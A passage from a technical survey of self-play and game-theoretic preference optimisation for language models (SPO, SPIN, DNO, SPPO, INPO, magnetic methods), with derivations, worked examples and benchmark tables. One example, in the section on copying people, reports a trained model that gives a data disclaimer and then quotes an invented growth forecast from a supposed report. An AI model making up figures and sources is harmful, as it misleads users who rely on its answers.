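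This argument follows Fey (2011), who points out in *Symmetric Games With Only Asymmetric Equilibria* that it needs the zero-sum condition only for interchangeability. Nash had already proved that every finite symmetric game, zero-sum or not, has an equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy, but this can fail when there are infinitely many strategies. In one of Fey's examples, two players each pick a number from 0 to 1 and both receive the larger number, except that both get nothing if both pick 1. It is an equilibrium for one player to pick 1 and the other to pick anything lower. But there is no equilibrium in which both use the same strategy, even a mixed one. If the shared strategy sometimes picks 1, a number just below 1 does better than 1, and if it never picks 1, a player does better by picking 1.

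Next, suppose two copies of the same no-regret algorithm start from the same policy. If both use $p_t$ in round $t$, the first learner would get $u(y,p_t)$ from response $y$. The second would get $-u(p_t,y)$, which antisymmetry turns into $u(y,p_t)$. Both learners therefore see the same payoffs and make the same update, so they also agree in round $t+1$, and in every round after that. The second copy adds nothing, and the developer can delete it. (If the algorithm uses random numbers, both copies have to use the same ones.)

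It remains to show that the average policy $\bar p$ is close to the minimax winner. Let $\mathrm{Reg}(T)$ be a bound on the learner's total regret over $T$ rounds:

$$\max_y \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(y,p_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(p_t,p_t) \le \mathrm{Reg}(T)$$

Every term of the second sum is zero, because it is a policy's payoff against itself. Dividing by $T$ leaves

$$\max_y u(y,\bar p) \le \frac{\mathrm{Reg}(T)}{T}$$

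Switching to another policy in either role can therefore gain at most $\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$, so the exploitability is at most $2\,\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$. Swamy and colleagues call a policy with this guarantee a $2\,\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$-approximate minimax winner. For multiplicative weights with $n$ options, they use a regret bound of $4\sqrt{T\log n}$. With 1,000 options and 100,000 rounds, this bound means that no rival can beat the average policy more than 51.7% of the time.

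The bound assumes that the learner sees how every option would have done in each round. Swamy and colleagues extend it to learners that see only one comparison per round. These learners divide each observed payoff by the probability of choosing the option that produced it, which makes the estimates correct on average, though noisy. The error still shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

Learning by having one copy of an algorithm play against itself predates its use in RLHF. In *On algorithmically boosting fixed-point computations*, Avramopoulos and Vasiloglou (2023) study multiplicative weights playing against itself in antisymmetric games, and trace the convergence of its average to Freund and Schapire (1999). Swamy and colleagues contribute a version that covers any no-regret algorithm and tasks with many steps.

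### What breaks in a general-sum game

Part of the proof survives in a symmetric general-sum game. Two identical learners still see the same payoffs, so one copy can still stand in for both. But a policy's payoff against itself is no longer always zero, and the regret bound says only that

$$\max_y u(y,\bar p) \le \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(p_t,p_t) + \frac{\mathrm{Reg}(T)}{T}$$

$\bar p$ is close to an equilibrium only if the left side is close to $u(\bar p,\bar p)$. Low regret doesn't guarantee this, because the policies $p_t$ may do much better against themselves than their average does against itself.

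A small change to rock-paper-scissors causes the problem. A win now scores 1/2, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores 0. The only equilibrium is still to show each sign a third of the time. Viossat (2012), in *Game dynamics and Nash equilibria*, describes one population playing this game against itself under the replicator dynamic, the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights. Unless it starts at the equilibrium, play spirals outwards until nearly everyone shows the same sign for long stretches, then moves on to the next sign. The average over time never settles and keeps moving around a triangle whose corners are mixtures of about 57%, 29% and 14%.

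The learner has almost no regret while this happens, because it mostly ties with itself and gets about 0. But two players who used the average policy at a corner of the triangle would often show different signs, and each would lose 1/7 on average. Either could raise its payoff to 0 by always showing the right sign. Avramopoulos and Vasiloglou prove that the average policy approaches the equilibrium in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where a win pays 1, as much as a loss costs.

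Other learning rules don't solve this. Like fictitious play, multiplicative weights ends up cycling in Shapley's game, according to *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026). In *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, Soleymani and Piliouras (2026) give a learning rule whose total regret stays below a fixed bound in any finite game, however long the players use it. Even this rule guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium in general-sum games.

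A policy and its reward model fit the theorem's assumptions even less well. They make different kinds of choices and have different objectives, so one learner can't play both roles.

### A faster rate when one response clearly wins

No-regret algorithms generally converge slowly, but Swamy and colleagues prove that multiplicative weights converge much faster when people agree on the best response. Suppose one of $n$ responses beats every other by at least $\Delta$ on the scale from −1 to 1, and no other response beats another by more than $\Delta$. The error after $T$ rounds is then roughly proportional to $n/(\Delta T)$, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

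The best response ties with itself and beats anything else by at least $\Delta$. Any alternative loses to the best response by at least $\Delta$ and beats anything else by at most $\Delta$. The best response therefore never scores lower than the alternative, so its probability never falls below its initial $1/n$. Its lead in each round is at least $\Delta$ times its own probability, so the alternative's probability shrinks exponentially. The policy then rarely picks anything but the best response, and total regret almost stops growing.

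For example, suppose a policy starts with ten equally likely responses. One wins 70% of its comparisons with each of the others, and the others tie with one another. With a step size of 1, the policy gives the best response with probability 99.7% after 20 updates. The average policy improves more slowly because it includes the early rounds. It gives a worse response about 6% of the time when averaged over 100 rounds, and about 0.6% when averaged over 1,000.

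The limit on how much the other responses can differ is stricter than necessary. The argument requires only that the best response does at least as well as every alternative against each opponent, which is always true under the Bradley-Terry model. The dependence on $n$ matters more for language models, which have enormously many possible responses. Starting from a fine-tuned model replaces $1/n$ with that model's probability of giving the best response, but that probability may also be tiny.

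### SPO in practice

Swamy and colleagues designed SPO for tasks in which an agent takes a sequence of actions, and the preferences compare whole trajectories, the records of everything that happened in an attempt. (*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) introduces a different method with a similar name, SPPO.) Each round of the practical version has four steps:

1. The current policy produces a trajectory.
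2. The preference function compares it with each trajectory in a queue of recent ones, usually 10 to 100. The average result is the new trajectory's reward.
3. The program divides this reward equally among the trajectory's steps and passes it to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, such as PPO, which updates the policy.
4. The new trajectory joins the queue and the oldest one leaves.

If a trajectory beats seven of the ten in the queue and loses to three, its reward is 0.4. If it has 200 steps, each step gets 0.002. Dividing the reward this way doesn't change which policies are best, because the step rewards still add up to the original reward. Swamy and colleagues found that it sped up learning considerably.

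The win rate works like a reward model that changes with the policy. A mediocre trajectory can win most of its comparisons early in training, but it would win fewer as the policy improves. Stored rewards therefore go out of date, so in some experiments Swamy and colleagues cut the amount of past experience they kept for training to a tenth.

The theoretical version keeps a separate no-regret learner for every possible history within a trajectory. With $H$ steps per trajectory and $|A|$ actions at each step, its average policy after $T$ rounds has an error of at most $8H\sqrt{\log|A|/T}$. Trajectories ten times as long may therefore need 100 times as many rounds to reach the same error. PPO and similar algorithms only approximate these updates, so the guarantee doesn't cover the version that Swamy and colleagues tested.

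They also argue for comparing the policy's own outputs, instead of learning from a fixed dataset as DPO does. Suppose a model completes "The … orbits around the …", and the data contain only one comparison, which prefers "Moon, Earth" to "Moon, Sun". The model usually starts with "Moon" but occasionally with "Earth". One policy always ends with "Earth". Another ends with "Earth" after "Moon" and with "Sun" after "Earth". Each sentence in the data has the same probability under both policies, so their DPO loss is the same, although the first policy sometimes writes that the Earth orbits around the Earth. A method that samples from the policy would eventually produce that sentence, which would lose its comparisons.

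### Cyclic preferences

In all the experiments, a program supplied the preferences, and both SPO and the competing method could query it throughout training. The competing method kept retraining a reward model on the policy's recent trajectories, which made it stronger than standard RLHF. When Swamy and colleagues froze the reward model partway through training, the method consistently performed worse.

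The simplest test had three options and the same kind of groups as the example from Munos and colleagues, so the exact minimax winner is easy to calculate. Swamy and colleagues varied the group sizes, trained with PPO for 50 million steps using a queue of 1,000 trajectories, and measured how often the policy chose each option over the whole run. SPO's frequencies matched the exact solution almost perfectly, while the policy trained on a reward model typically ended up choosing only one option.

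In theory, a reward model retrained often enough could also lead the policy to the minimax winner on average, because it would behave like SPO's changing win rate. When Swamy and colleagues retrained the model more often, learning became unstable. With less frequent retraining, the policy settled on an arbitrary option too early. The comparison therefore shows that this reward-model method was hard to get working on cyclic preferences, but not that every such method must fail.

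A second test used a simulated four-legged robot. A trajectory lost to any that ended in the 45-degree slice just ahead of it, and ending further from the starting point was better up to a distance of 10. At the minimax winner, the robot should head in every direction equally often. During training, its end position swept around in full circles with a radius of about 10, so its average behaviour over training was roughly right. But the steady sweep suggests that the policy favoured one direction at any one time, and that a rival aiming slightly further round would have beaten it. The theory predicts this cycling for a no-regret learner with no penalty.

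### Clean, noisy and history-dependent goals

The other experiments used a standard set of simulated robot tasks. With clean labels, the trajectory with the higher true reward always won the comparison. This should favour a reward model, since there is a true reward to learn, but SPO learned at least as fast. It also used about 1 million comparisons, against 2.5 million for the reward-model method, though neither method was designed to use few. Collecting that many comparisons from people would be far more expensive than generating them with a program.

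SPO did less well when the program reversed some of the preference labels at random. It kept up with the reward model on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others. Reversing a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels multiplies every expected payoff by $1-2\epsilon$, so it doesn't change the equilibrium and only makes the rewards noisier. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$ and the queue holds 100 trajectories. The expected rewards of trajectories that truly beat 60% and 40% of the queue differ by 0.24, and each reward has a random error of about 0.08. With a queue of 10, the error is about 0.25, as large as the difference. A reward model can average out noise across all the comparisons it was trained on. Swamy and colleagues suggest that a learned preference model might do the same for SPO, but they didn't test one.

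In the last experiment, the robot had to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its reward in the final quarter of the trajectory below a limit. A robot that obeyed the limit and earned reward at a constant rate could collect at most four times the limit. Robots trained with SPO consistently exceeded that total by moving freely at first and holding back at the end, while those trained with the reward-model method often did not exceed it.

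We can learn little about games from this result. The reward model scored each step from the current state and action alone, so it couldn't represent a rule that applied only to the final quarter. A reward model that scored whole trajectories could have represented it, and reward models for language score whole responses. Only the experiments with cyclic preferences tested something that no reward model can represent.

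### What changes with prompts

Swamy and colleagues trained no language models. They do show that, for a single prompt $x$, their theoretical update becomes multiplicative weights over whole responses:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\, u(y,\pi_t \mid x)\big)$$

Apart from the scale of the payoffs, Swamy et al.'s algorithm is Nash-MD without the penalty or the mixing, so the current policy can cycle around the minimax winner. The guarantee covers only a mixture of all the policies from training, but the practical version returns the single policy that does best on validation data. This is reasonable if one response clearly wins. If preferences form a cycle, each policy may beat some of the others and lose to the rest, so which one does best depends on the opponents the developer picks for validation. Swamy et al. note that an optimistic algorithm would make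 the current policy converge too, but they didn't use one in their experiments.

The queue doesn't carry over to tasks with prompts either. A robot faces the same task in every attempt, so any two trajectories are comparable, but comparing an answer about tax law with a poem written for an earlier prompt is meaningless. Swamy and colleagues instead sample at least two responses to the same prompt and reward each by its win rate against the others. *REBEL* (2024) describes this version for language models, with a learned preference model as the judge.

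Training takes more compute when several responses are sampled. Comparing every pair among 16 responses takes 120 comparisons per prompt, whereas a simple knockout tournament takes 15. *ArenaRL* (2026) tested five tournament formats for training language agents and found that a seeded knockout gave a good balance between accuracy and efficiency. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) uses the full pairwise win rate as a baseline for its own tournament-based rewards.

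Win rates may help even when the judge can't represent cyclic preferences. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a study of image generation, found that training directly on a reward model's scores made the images drift towards a dark style. The drift was much weaker when it used the same scores only to pick the winner of each comparison and rewarded images by their win rates. This benefit can't have come from handling cyclic preferences, because the comparisons still relied on scores, which can't represent cycles. One likely reason is that a win rate ignores the size of the lead, so an image with an extreme score earns no more than one that barely comes first.

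## Chen et al. and self-play against human demonstrations

Unlike the preference game, Chen and colleagues' method, SPIN, does not need a judge that can compare any two responses. It needs only the data used for supervised fine-tuning, a set of prompts with one good response to each. It is RLHF only in a broad sense, because people supply examples but never compare responses, and there is no separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

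### From telling texts apart to the DPO loss

SPIN has two players, a generator and a discriminator. (Chen and colleagues call them the opponent and the main player.) The generator is the model from the previous round, $\pi_t$, which writes a response $y'$ to each prompt. The discriminator is a function $f$ that should give the human response $y$ a higher score than $y'$. Simply maximising the average gap would let the scores grow without limit, so SPIN minimises a logistic loss instead:

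$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(f(x,y) - f(x,y')\big)\big]$$

The generator then looks for a policy whose responses get high scores, with a KL penalty for moving away from the previous version:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[f(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)$$

This is the RLHF objective with $f$ as the reward and $\pi_t$ as the reference policy, so the solution is $\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\exp(f(x,y)/\lambda)$.

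Chen and colleagues avoid training two networks by considering only discriminators of the form $f(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}$, where $\pi$ is itself a language model. Substituting this score into the solution gives back $\pi$. The policy that defines the discriminator is therefore also the generator's best response to it, and one training run updates both players. What remains is a loss on the policy alone:

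$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPIN}}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the DPO loss with the human response always the winner, the model's own response always the loser, and the model's previous version as the reference policy. NVIDIA's training toolkit implements SPIN this way, by running DPO and updating the reference policy after each round (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *NeMo-Aligner*).

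The human response isn't always better. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, got worse length-adjusted results from a similar rule than from one that counted the model's response as the winner when a judge rated it higher.

### Where training can stop

Chen and colleagues prove that SPIN can stop only when the model's distribution of responses, $\pi_t$, equals the human distribution, $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$. They assume that the network can represent the human distribution and, for one direction of the proof, that $\lambda$ is suitably chosen.

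SPIN stops there because no policy has a lower loss than the current one when the two distributions are equal. In that case, $y$ and $y'$ are interchangeable, so any gap between their scores is as likely as its negative. The loss is convex, so its average over a gap and its negative is at least its value at zero, $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The current policy has exactly this loss because its gap is zero on every pair. If the distributions differ, some other policy has a lower loss and training continues.

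The theorem doesn't show that training gets there. With the logistic loss, the exact result of a round is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

For any two responses, let $d_t$ be the model's log-odds of giving the first over the second, minus the human log-odds. The formula implies $d_{t+1} = (1 - 1/\lambda)\,d_t$, so exact training converges only if $\lambda$ is above 1/2. If people give two responses equally often and the model gives the first 60% of the time, one round with $\lambda = 1$ brings the model to 50%. With $\lambda = 5$, it moves only to 58%. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it overshoots to 2.5%, and after the next round it gives the first response almost every time.

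Chen and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.1$ in every round but the last. They probably avoided such swings because they made only two passes over the data in each round, with a very small learning rate, so training would stop well short of the exact minimum.

### In what sense this is a Nash equilibrium

Chen and colleagues compare SPIN to a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces samples and a separate discriminator learns to tell them from real data. The equilibrium is easiest to see with the simple average gap as the discriminator's payoff:

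$$J(\pi, f) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{data}}}[f(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[f(x,y)]$$

If the generator's payoff is $-J$, the game is zero-sum. The players are in equilibrium when the generator matches the human distribution and the discriminator gives every response the same score. The discriminator can't gain by changing its scores, because $J$ is zero for any $f$ when the distributions match. The generator can't gain either, because $J$ is zero for any policy when all scores are equal. No other policy can be part of an equilibrium, since the discriminator could gain by giving higher scores to responses that people write more often than the model does.

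With the logistic loss, the players' payoffs no longer add up to a constant, but the same pair is still an equilibrium. SPIN stops at this equilibrium. When a round leaves the policy unchanged ($\pi = \pi_t$), the score $\lambda \log(\pi/\pi_t)$ is zero for every response.

The equilibrium in SPIN is between a policy and a discriminator, even though SPIN is a self-play method. Both players in the preference game choose policies and have the same aim, whereas the old and new versions of the model in SPIN have different roles. The old version stays frozen while the new one trains, so each round is an ordinary optimisation problem and the game exists only across rounds. In a GAN, by contrast, both networks usually keep changing throughout training.

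Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a convergence result for a closely related procedure in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*. If all scores stay between $-R$ and $R$, the exploitability of the average policy and average discriminator after $K$ rounds is at most proportional to $R^2/\sqrt{K}$. The proof uses the simple average gap and also penalises large changes in the discriminator. The guarantee doesn't cover SPIN, which uses the logistic loss, puts no limit on the scores and keeps the latest policy.

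### Copying people and pleasing them

SPIN's target can be very different from the minimax winner. Suppose 70% of human writers answer a prompt with A and 30% with B, but readers prefer B to A 80% of the time. A perfect SPIN model gives A 70% of the time. The minimax winner always gives B, and beats the SPIN model in $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 71\%$ of comparisons.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed human target limits performance, and they suggest a changing target to overcome this. Supervised fine-tuning has the same ideal solution, so in theory SPIN's only advantage is that it might get closer to the target with the same data. This is plausible because supervised fine-tuning only makes the human responses more likely, while SPIN also makes the model's own typical mistakes less likely.

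In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an early version of the model invents precise percentages for how people commute in Southampton. The target response opens with a disclaimer about having no current data, and so does the response from the next version of the model. In another example, the target response again declines to give figures, but a version of the model from two rounds later repeats the disclaimer and then quotes a growth forecast of 2.3% from a supposed 2019 report. The model may have learned to give the disclaimer better than it learned to avoid inventing figures.

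### The original results

Chen and colleagues started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, a 7-billion-parameter model that the company Hugging Face had already fine-tuned on about 200,000 dialogues from a dataset called UltraChat. They took 50,000 prompts from the same dialogues and ran four rounds. From the second round on, they trained against responses from the last two versions of the model. The Open LLM Leaderboard average covers six automatic tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, and in MT-Bench a language model grades answers out of 10:

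| | Leaderboard average | Change | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | | 5.94 |
| Round 1 | 60.80 | +2.66 | 6.46 |
| Round 2 | 62.12 | +1.32 | 6.65 |
| Round 3 | 62.97 | +0.85 | 6.78 |
| Round 4 | 63.16 | +0.19 | |

More than three quarters of the leaderboard gain came from two tests, GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), while scores on two others fell slightly. Another epoch of supervised fine-tuning lowered the average to 57.23. Training for longer in round 1 did not match the results of round 2, which suggests that fresh responses from the model matter.

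The gains shrink from round to round, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the model had reached a limit. But they also cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised $\lambda$ to 5 for the last one. Both changes would have slowed training even if the model had not reached a limit.

A model trained with DPO from the same starting point, on about 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, averaged 61.31. SPIN passed it in the second round without using any comparisons. However, the leaderboard doesn't measure which responses people prefer, which is what DPO trains for. Running DPO after SPIN raised the average to 64.05, so the comparisons contained something useful that the demonstrations did not.

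OpenAI's models wrote the "human" responses in this experiment, which came from the UltraChat dialogues. SPIN needed no stronger model as a judge, but it trained its model to imitate a stronger model's answers, and the quality of those answers limited how good the trained model could become.

### Later tests of SPIN

Other researchers have found smaller and less steady gains. A few months after SPIN's release, Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, described its performance as unstable. They proposed two remedies familiar from constant-sum games. One adds a KL penalty towards the starting model, which amounts to replacing the previous policy in the loss with a geometric mixture, as in Nash-MD. The other borrows from fictitious play and trains against all earlier versions of the model.

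Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, and Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, reran SPIN for five rounds, also with 50,000 UltraChat examples. Each used an average of ten tests, though not the same ten:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (*SPACE*) | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
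| Zephyr-7B (*Triplets Better Than Pairs*) | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |

In both cases, performance peaked in the third round and then declined. *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization* (2025) found no improvement after the first round on the six tests that Chen and colleagues used, with averages of 59.0, 58.6 and 58.6.

SPIN's advantage over supervised fine-tuning has not held up well either. In the Zephyr-7B experiment, supervised fine-tuning on all 200,000 examples reached 42.01, above SPIN's best score, whereas Chen and colleagues had found that more of it made the model worse. Li and colleagues compared the methods on three models with 50,000 examples and five random seeds. Averaged over their four tests, the scores were:

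| | Start | Supervised fine-tuning | SPIN, round 3 | SPIF, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 74.0 |

SPIN and supervised fine-tuning perform almost equally. SPIF is Li and colleagues' own variant, and all of these reruns come from developers of rival methods, who had less reason to tune SPIN carefully. Still, the reruns all show only a modest improvement from SPIN.

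### Why SPIN may be unstable, and what replaced it

The SPACE and Triplets papers blame the loss itself. They argue that once the model's responses match the human ones, the gap vanishes, the loss becomes constant and every policy is equally good. This is true if the loss is just the average gap, or if the model reproduces each human response word for word, but not for the logistic loss when the distributions match and individual responses still vary. In that case, any policy other than the current one has a higher expected loss.

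I think a limited number of examples is a more likely cause. With one human response and one model response per prompt, a network can keep lowering the loss by memorising which is which, even if the distributions already match. This fits Li and colleagues' measurements, in which SPIN's gradients fell from near $10^4$ to about $10^{-4}$ while its scores grew very large. At the equilibrium, the discriminator can't distinguish the responses and the loss is 0.69. Large score gaps with vanishing gradients suggest instead that the discriminator has separated nearly every training pair and the loss is close to zero.

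The loss also rewards only the gap between two responses. In the SPACE experiments, SPIN made the human responses less likely than before and widened the gap only because the model's own responses fell faster. The SPACE method instead classifies each response separately as human or generated:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right) + \log \sigma\!\left(-\log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

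The exact minimum is the human distribution, so one round of perfect optimization would reach it, as in SPIN with $\lambda = 1$. In practice, SPACE made the human responses more likely and improved in every round, reaching 52.43 on Mistral-7B.

SPIF sets a fixed positive target for the scores of human responses and a fixed negative target for the scores of the model's responses, and penalises the squared distance from these targets. The loss therefore doesn't keep pushing the scores apart when a pair is already well separated, and the gradients stayed between about 10 and 100.

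T-SPIN, the method in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, adds a third response to SPIN. This response comes from the original model and should rank below the current model's. T-SPIN also removes the reference policy, so a response's score is its log-probability. Wang, Sun and colleagues removed it because nearly half of the examples they checked under SPIN had a higher score but a lower probability of being generated. T-SPIN improved steadily to 43.47 on Zephyr-7B.

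But without the reference policy, T-SPIN no longer stops at the human distribution, as SPIN does. If the model already matched that distribution, exactly minimising the main term of T-SPIN's loss would make every possible response equally likely. T-SPIN still outscored SPIN, so these benchmark gains are poor evidence that a model has moved closer to the equilibrium.

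## Later algorithms for the preference game and their measured results

Most later work on the preference game keeps the goal of Munos and colleagues or Swamy and colleagues and changes how a large model approximates it. Models trained with the new methods often score far above their starting models on chat benchmarks. It is less clear that the gains come from getting closer to an equilibrium, because the methods also use fresh samples, better labels and sometimes a stronger model's answers, and versions that drop part of the game theory often score nearly as well.

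### Removing the normalising constant

With win rates as payoffs and its normalising constant written out, Swamy and colleagues' exact self-play update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \frac{1}{Z_t}\,\pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,P(y \succ \pi_t)\big)$$

The constant $Z_t$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and calculating it requires summing over every possible response. Three methods from 2024 avoid this sum by turning the update into a loss on sampled responses.

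Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), which Corby Rosset and colleagues introduced, works with pairs of responses, so that $Z_t$ cancels as it does in DPO. Taking logarithms of the update for $y_1$ and $y_2$ and subtracting gives

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y_1)}{\pi_t(y_1)} - \log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y_2)}{\pi_t(y_2)}\right] = P(y_1 \succ \pi_t) - P(y_2 \succ \pi_t)$$

Let $\Delta^*$ be the right side, and let $\Delta_\pi$ be the left side with a trainable policy $\pi$ in place of $\pi_{t+1}$. DNO minimises

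$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\Delta^*)\log\sigma(\Delta_\pi) + \sigma(-\Delta^*)\log\sigma(-\Delta_\pi)\big]$$

which is lowest when $\Delta_\pi = \Delta^*$. If $y_1$ beats the current policy 80% of the time and $y_2$ beats it 30% of the time, then $\Delta^* = 0.5$ and the target $\sigma(\Delta^*)$ is about 0.62.

Estimating these win rates takes a lot of computation, so in the practical version of DNO, a judge model scores several responses to each prompt, and the policy trains with the ordinary DPO loss on pairs whose scores are far apart. This amounts to setting the target to 1. Tsai and colleagues point out that the exact target can't exceed $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, because win rates lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying both $\Delta^*$ and $\Delta_\pi$ by a large constant doesn't change the exact update, and it brings the target close to 1 only for pairs with a large $\Delta^*$. With a target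 of exactly 1, no finite $\Delta_\pi$ minimises the loss on a pair, so the size of the update depends on when training stops.

SPPO works with one response at a time and approximates $Z_t$. A response drawn from the current policy beats that policy half the time on average, so $\log Z_t$ is close to $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is small. (It is never smaller than $\eta/2$, and never larger by more than $\eta^2/8$.) SPPO therefore minimises the squared difference between $\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)}$ and

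$$\eta\left(\hat{P}(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12\right)$$

which is the target that Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, list for it. The estimate $\hat{P}$ comes from comparing the sampled responses with one another, which takes 28 comparisons for eight responses.

Iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO) needs only the winner of each comparison. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, keep the KL penalty, with weight $\tau$, and define

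$$h(y,y') = \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')} - (1-\eta\tau)\log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_t(y')} - \eta\tau\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}$$

After an exact mirror descent step, $h(y,y')$ equals $\eta$ times the difference between the two responses' win rates. INPO reaches the same result by sampling two responses from the current policy and minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(h(y_w,y_l) - \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big)^2\Big]$$

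The constant target works because it is averaged over wins and losses. Each comparison pulls the winner up by $\eta/2$ relative to the loser, so a response that wins a share $p$ of its comparisons gets an average pull of $\eta(p - \tfrac12)$. For two responses, these averages differ by $\eta$ times the difference in their win rates.

That proof requires both responses to be random samples from the current policy. It doesn't cover the experiments, in which Zhang and colleagues sampled eight responses, ran a knockout tournament to find the best and the worst in only 11 comparisons, and trained on that pair.

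### What INPO's comparisons show

Zhang and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 8B for three rounds. They varied both the method and the source of the labels, which was either a Bradley-Terry reward model or a preference model. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with its own, and a regression adjusts the win rate for length. Arena-Hard uses 500 technical questions. Win rates in per cent were:

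| Method | Labels from | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 16.0 | 10.2 |
| Iterative DPO | Reward model | 28.3 | 24.2 |
| Iterative DPO | Preference model | 28.5 | 29.6 |
| SPPO | Preference model | 32.8 | 29.2 |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.6 | 34.7 |
| INPO | Preference model | 42.6 | 37.8 |
| INPO without the KL penalty | Preference model | 41.6 | 36.5 |

Iterative DPO, which repeats DPO on fresh responses from the current model, gains about 12 points on AlpacaEval. INPO gains another 9 with the same reward model. Those 9 points can't come from handling cyclic preferences, because a reward model never produces a cycle. Last-iterate convergence probably doesn't explain them either, since dropping the penalty removes that guarantee but lowers the score by only about one point. Using the preference model instead of the reward model adds 5 points to INPO. Better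 labels may explain those 5 points, because the preference model was more accurate on a standard test. The rest of INPO's gain probably comes from the form of the loss and how well each method was tuned.

Iterative DPO also resembles the preference game. Suppose that each round draws pairs from the current policy and uses that policy as the reference. The best-fitting scores then reproduce each response's average win rate against the current policy, and the policy stops changing only when every response it gives wins exactly half its comparisons. The minimax winner also has this property, but the policy where iterative DPO stops may not be a minimax winner, because a response that it never gives could still beat it. Fresh samples are therefore part of what makes training a game, and no experiment can fully separate their effect from the effect of the game.

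### Getting a single good model out of self-play

The exact versions of DNO and SPPO converge only on average, so a developer would have to keep every past model. One remedy is the extragradient method, whose version with KL-limited steps has the name mirror-prox. In the preference game, its trial step and real step are

$$\pi'(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi')}$$

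In the cyclic game that illustrated Nash-MD, the equilibrium's KL divergence from the policy is 0.1446 before the update. An ordinary step with $\eta = 1$ raises it to 0.1455, while an extragradient step lowers it to 0.1437. For a language model, the extragradient method would require training twice per round and also generating responses from the trial policy. Optimistic methods avoid this extra work.

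Another remedy is to keep the KL penalty but move the reference policy. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, call the reference policy a magnet, because each update pulls the policy towards it:

$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_\pi\; P(\pi \succ \pi_k) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)$$

While the magnet is fixed, the upper bound on the policy's divergence from the penalised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of $1+\eta\tau$ per round, provided that $\eta \le \tau/L^2$, where $L$ bounds how fast win rates change with the policy. If $\tau = 0.1$ and $L = 1$, the largest allowed $\eta$ shrinks the bound by about 1% per round. Once the policy is near the penalised equilibrium, the policy becomes the new magnet and the process repeats.

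In the earlier example with two responses and a 60% majority, the penalised equilibrium for $\tau = 0.1$ gives the better response 73% of the time. Moving the magnet to this equilibrium and solving again raises the figure to 88%. Repeating the process raises it to 95%, and eventually close to the minimax winner's 100%.

The exact versions of these methods have the following guarantees, all of which assume known win rates and a policy that can assign any probabilities:

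| Method | Equilibrium reached | What converges | Rate over $T$ rounds | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNO, SPPO | Without penalty | Average policy | About $1/\sqrt{T}$ | Suitable step size |
| Nash-MD | Penalised | Current policy | $1/T$ | Shrinking steps |
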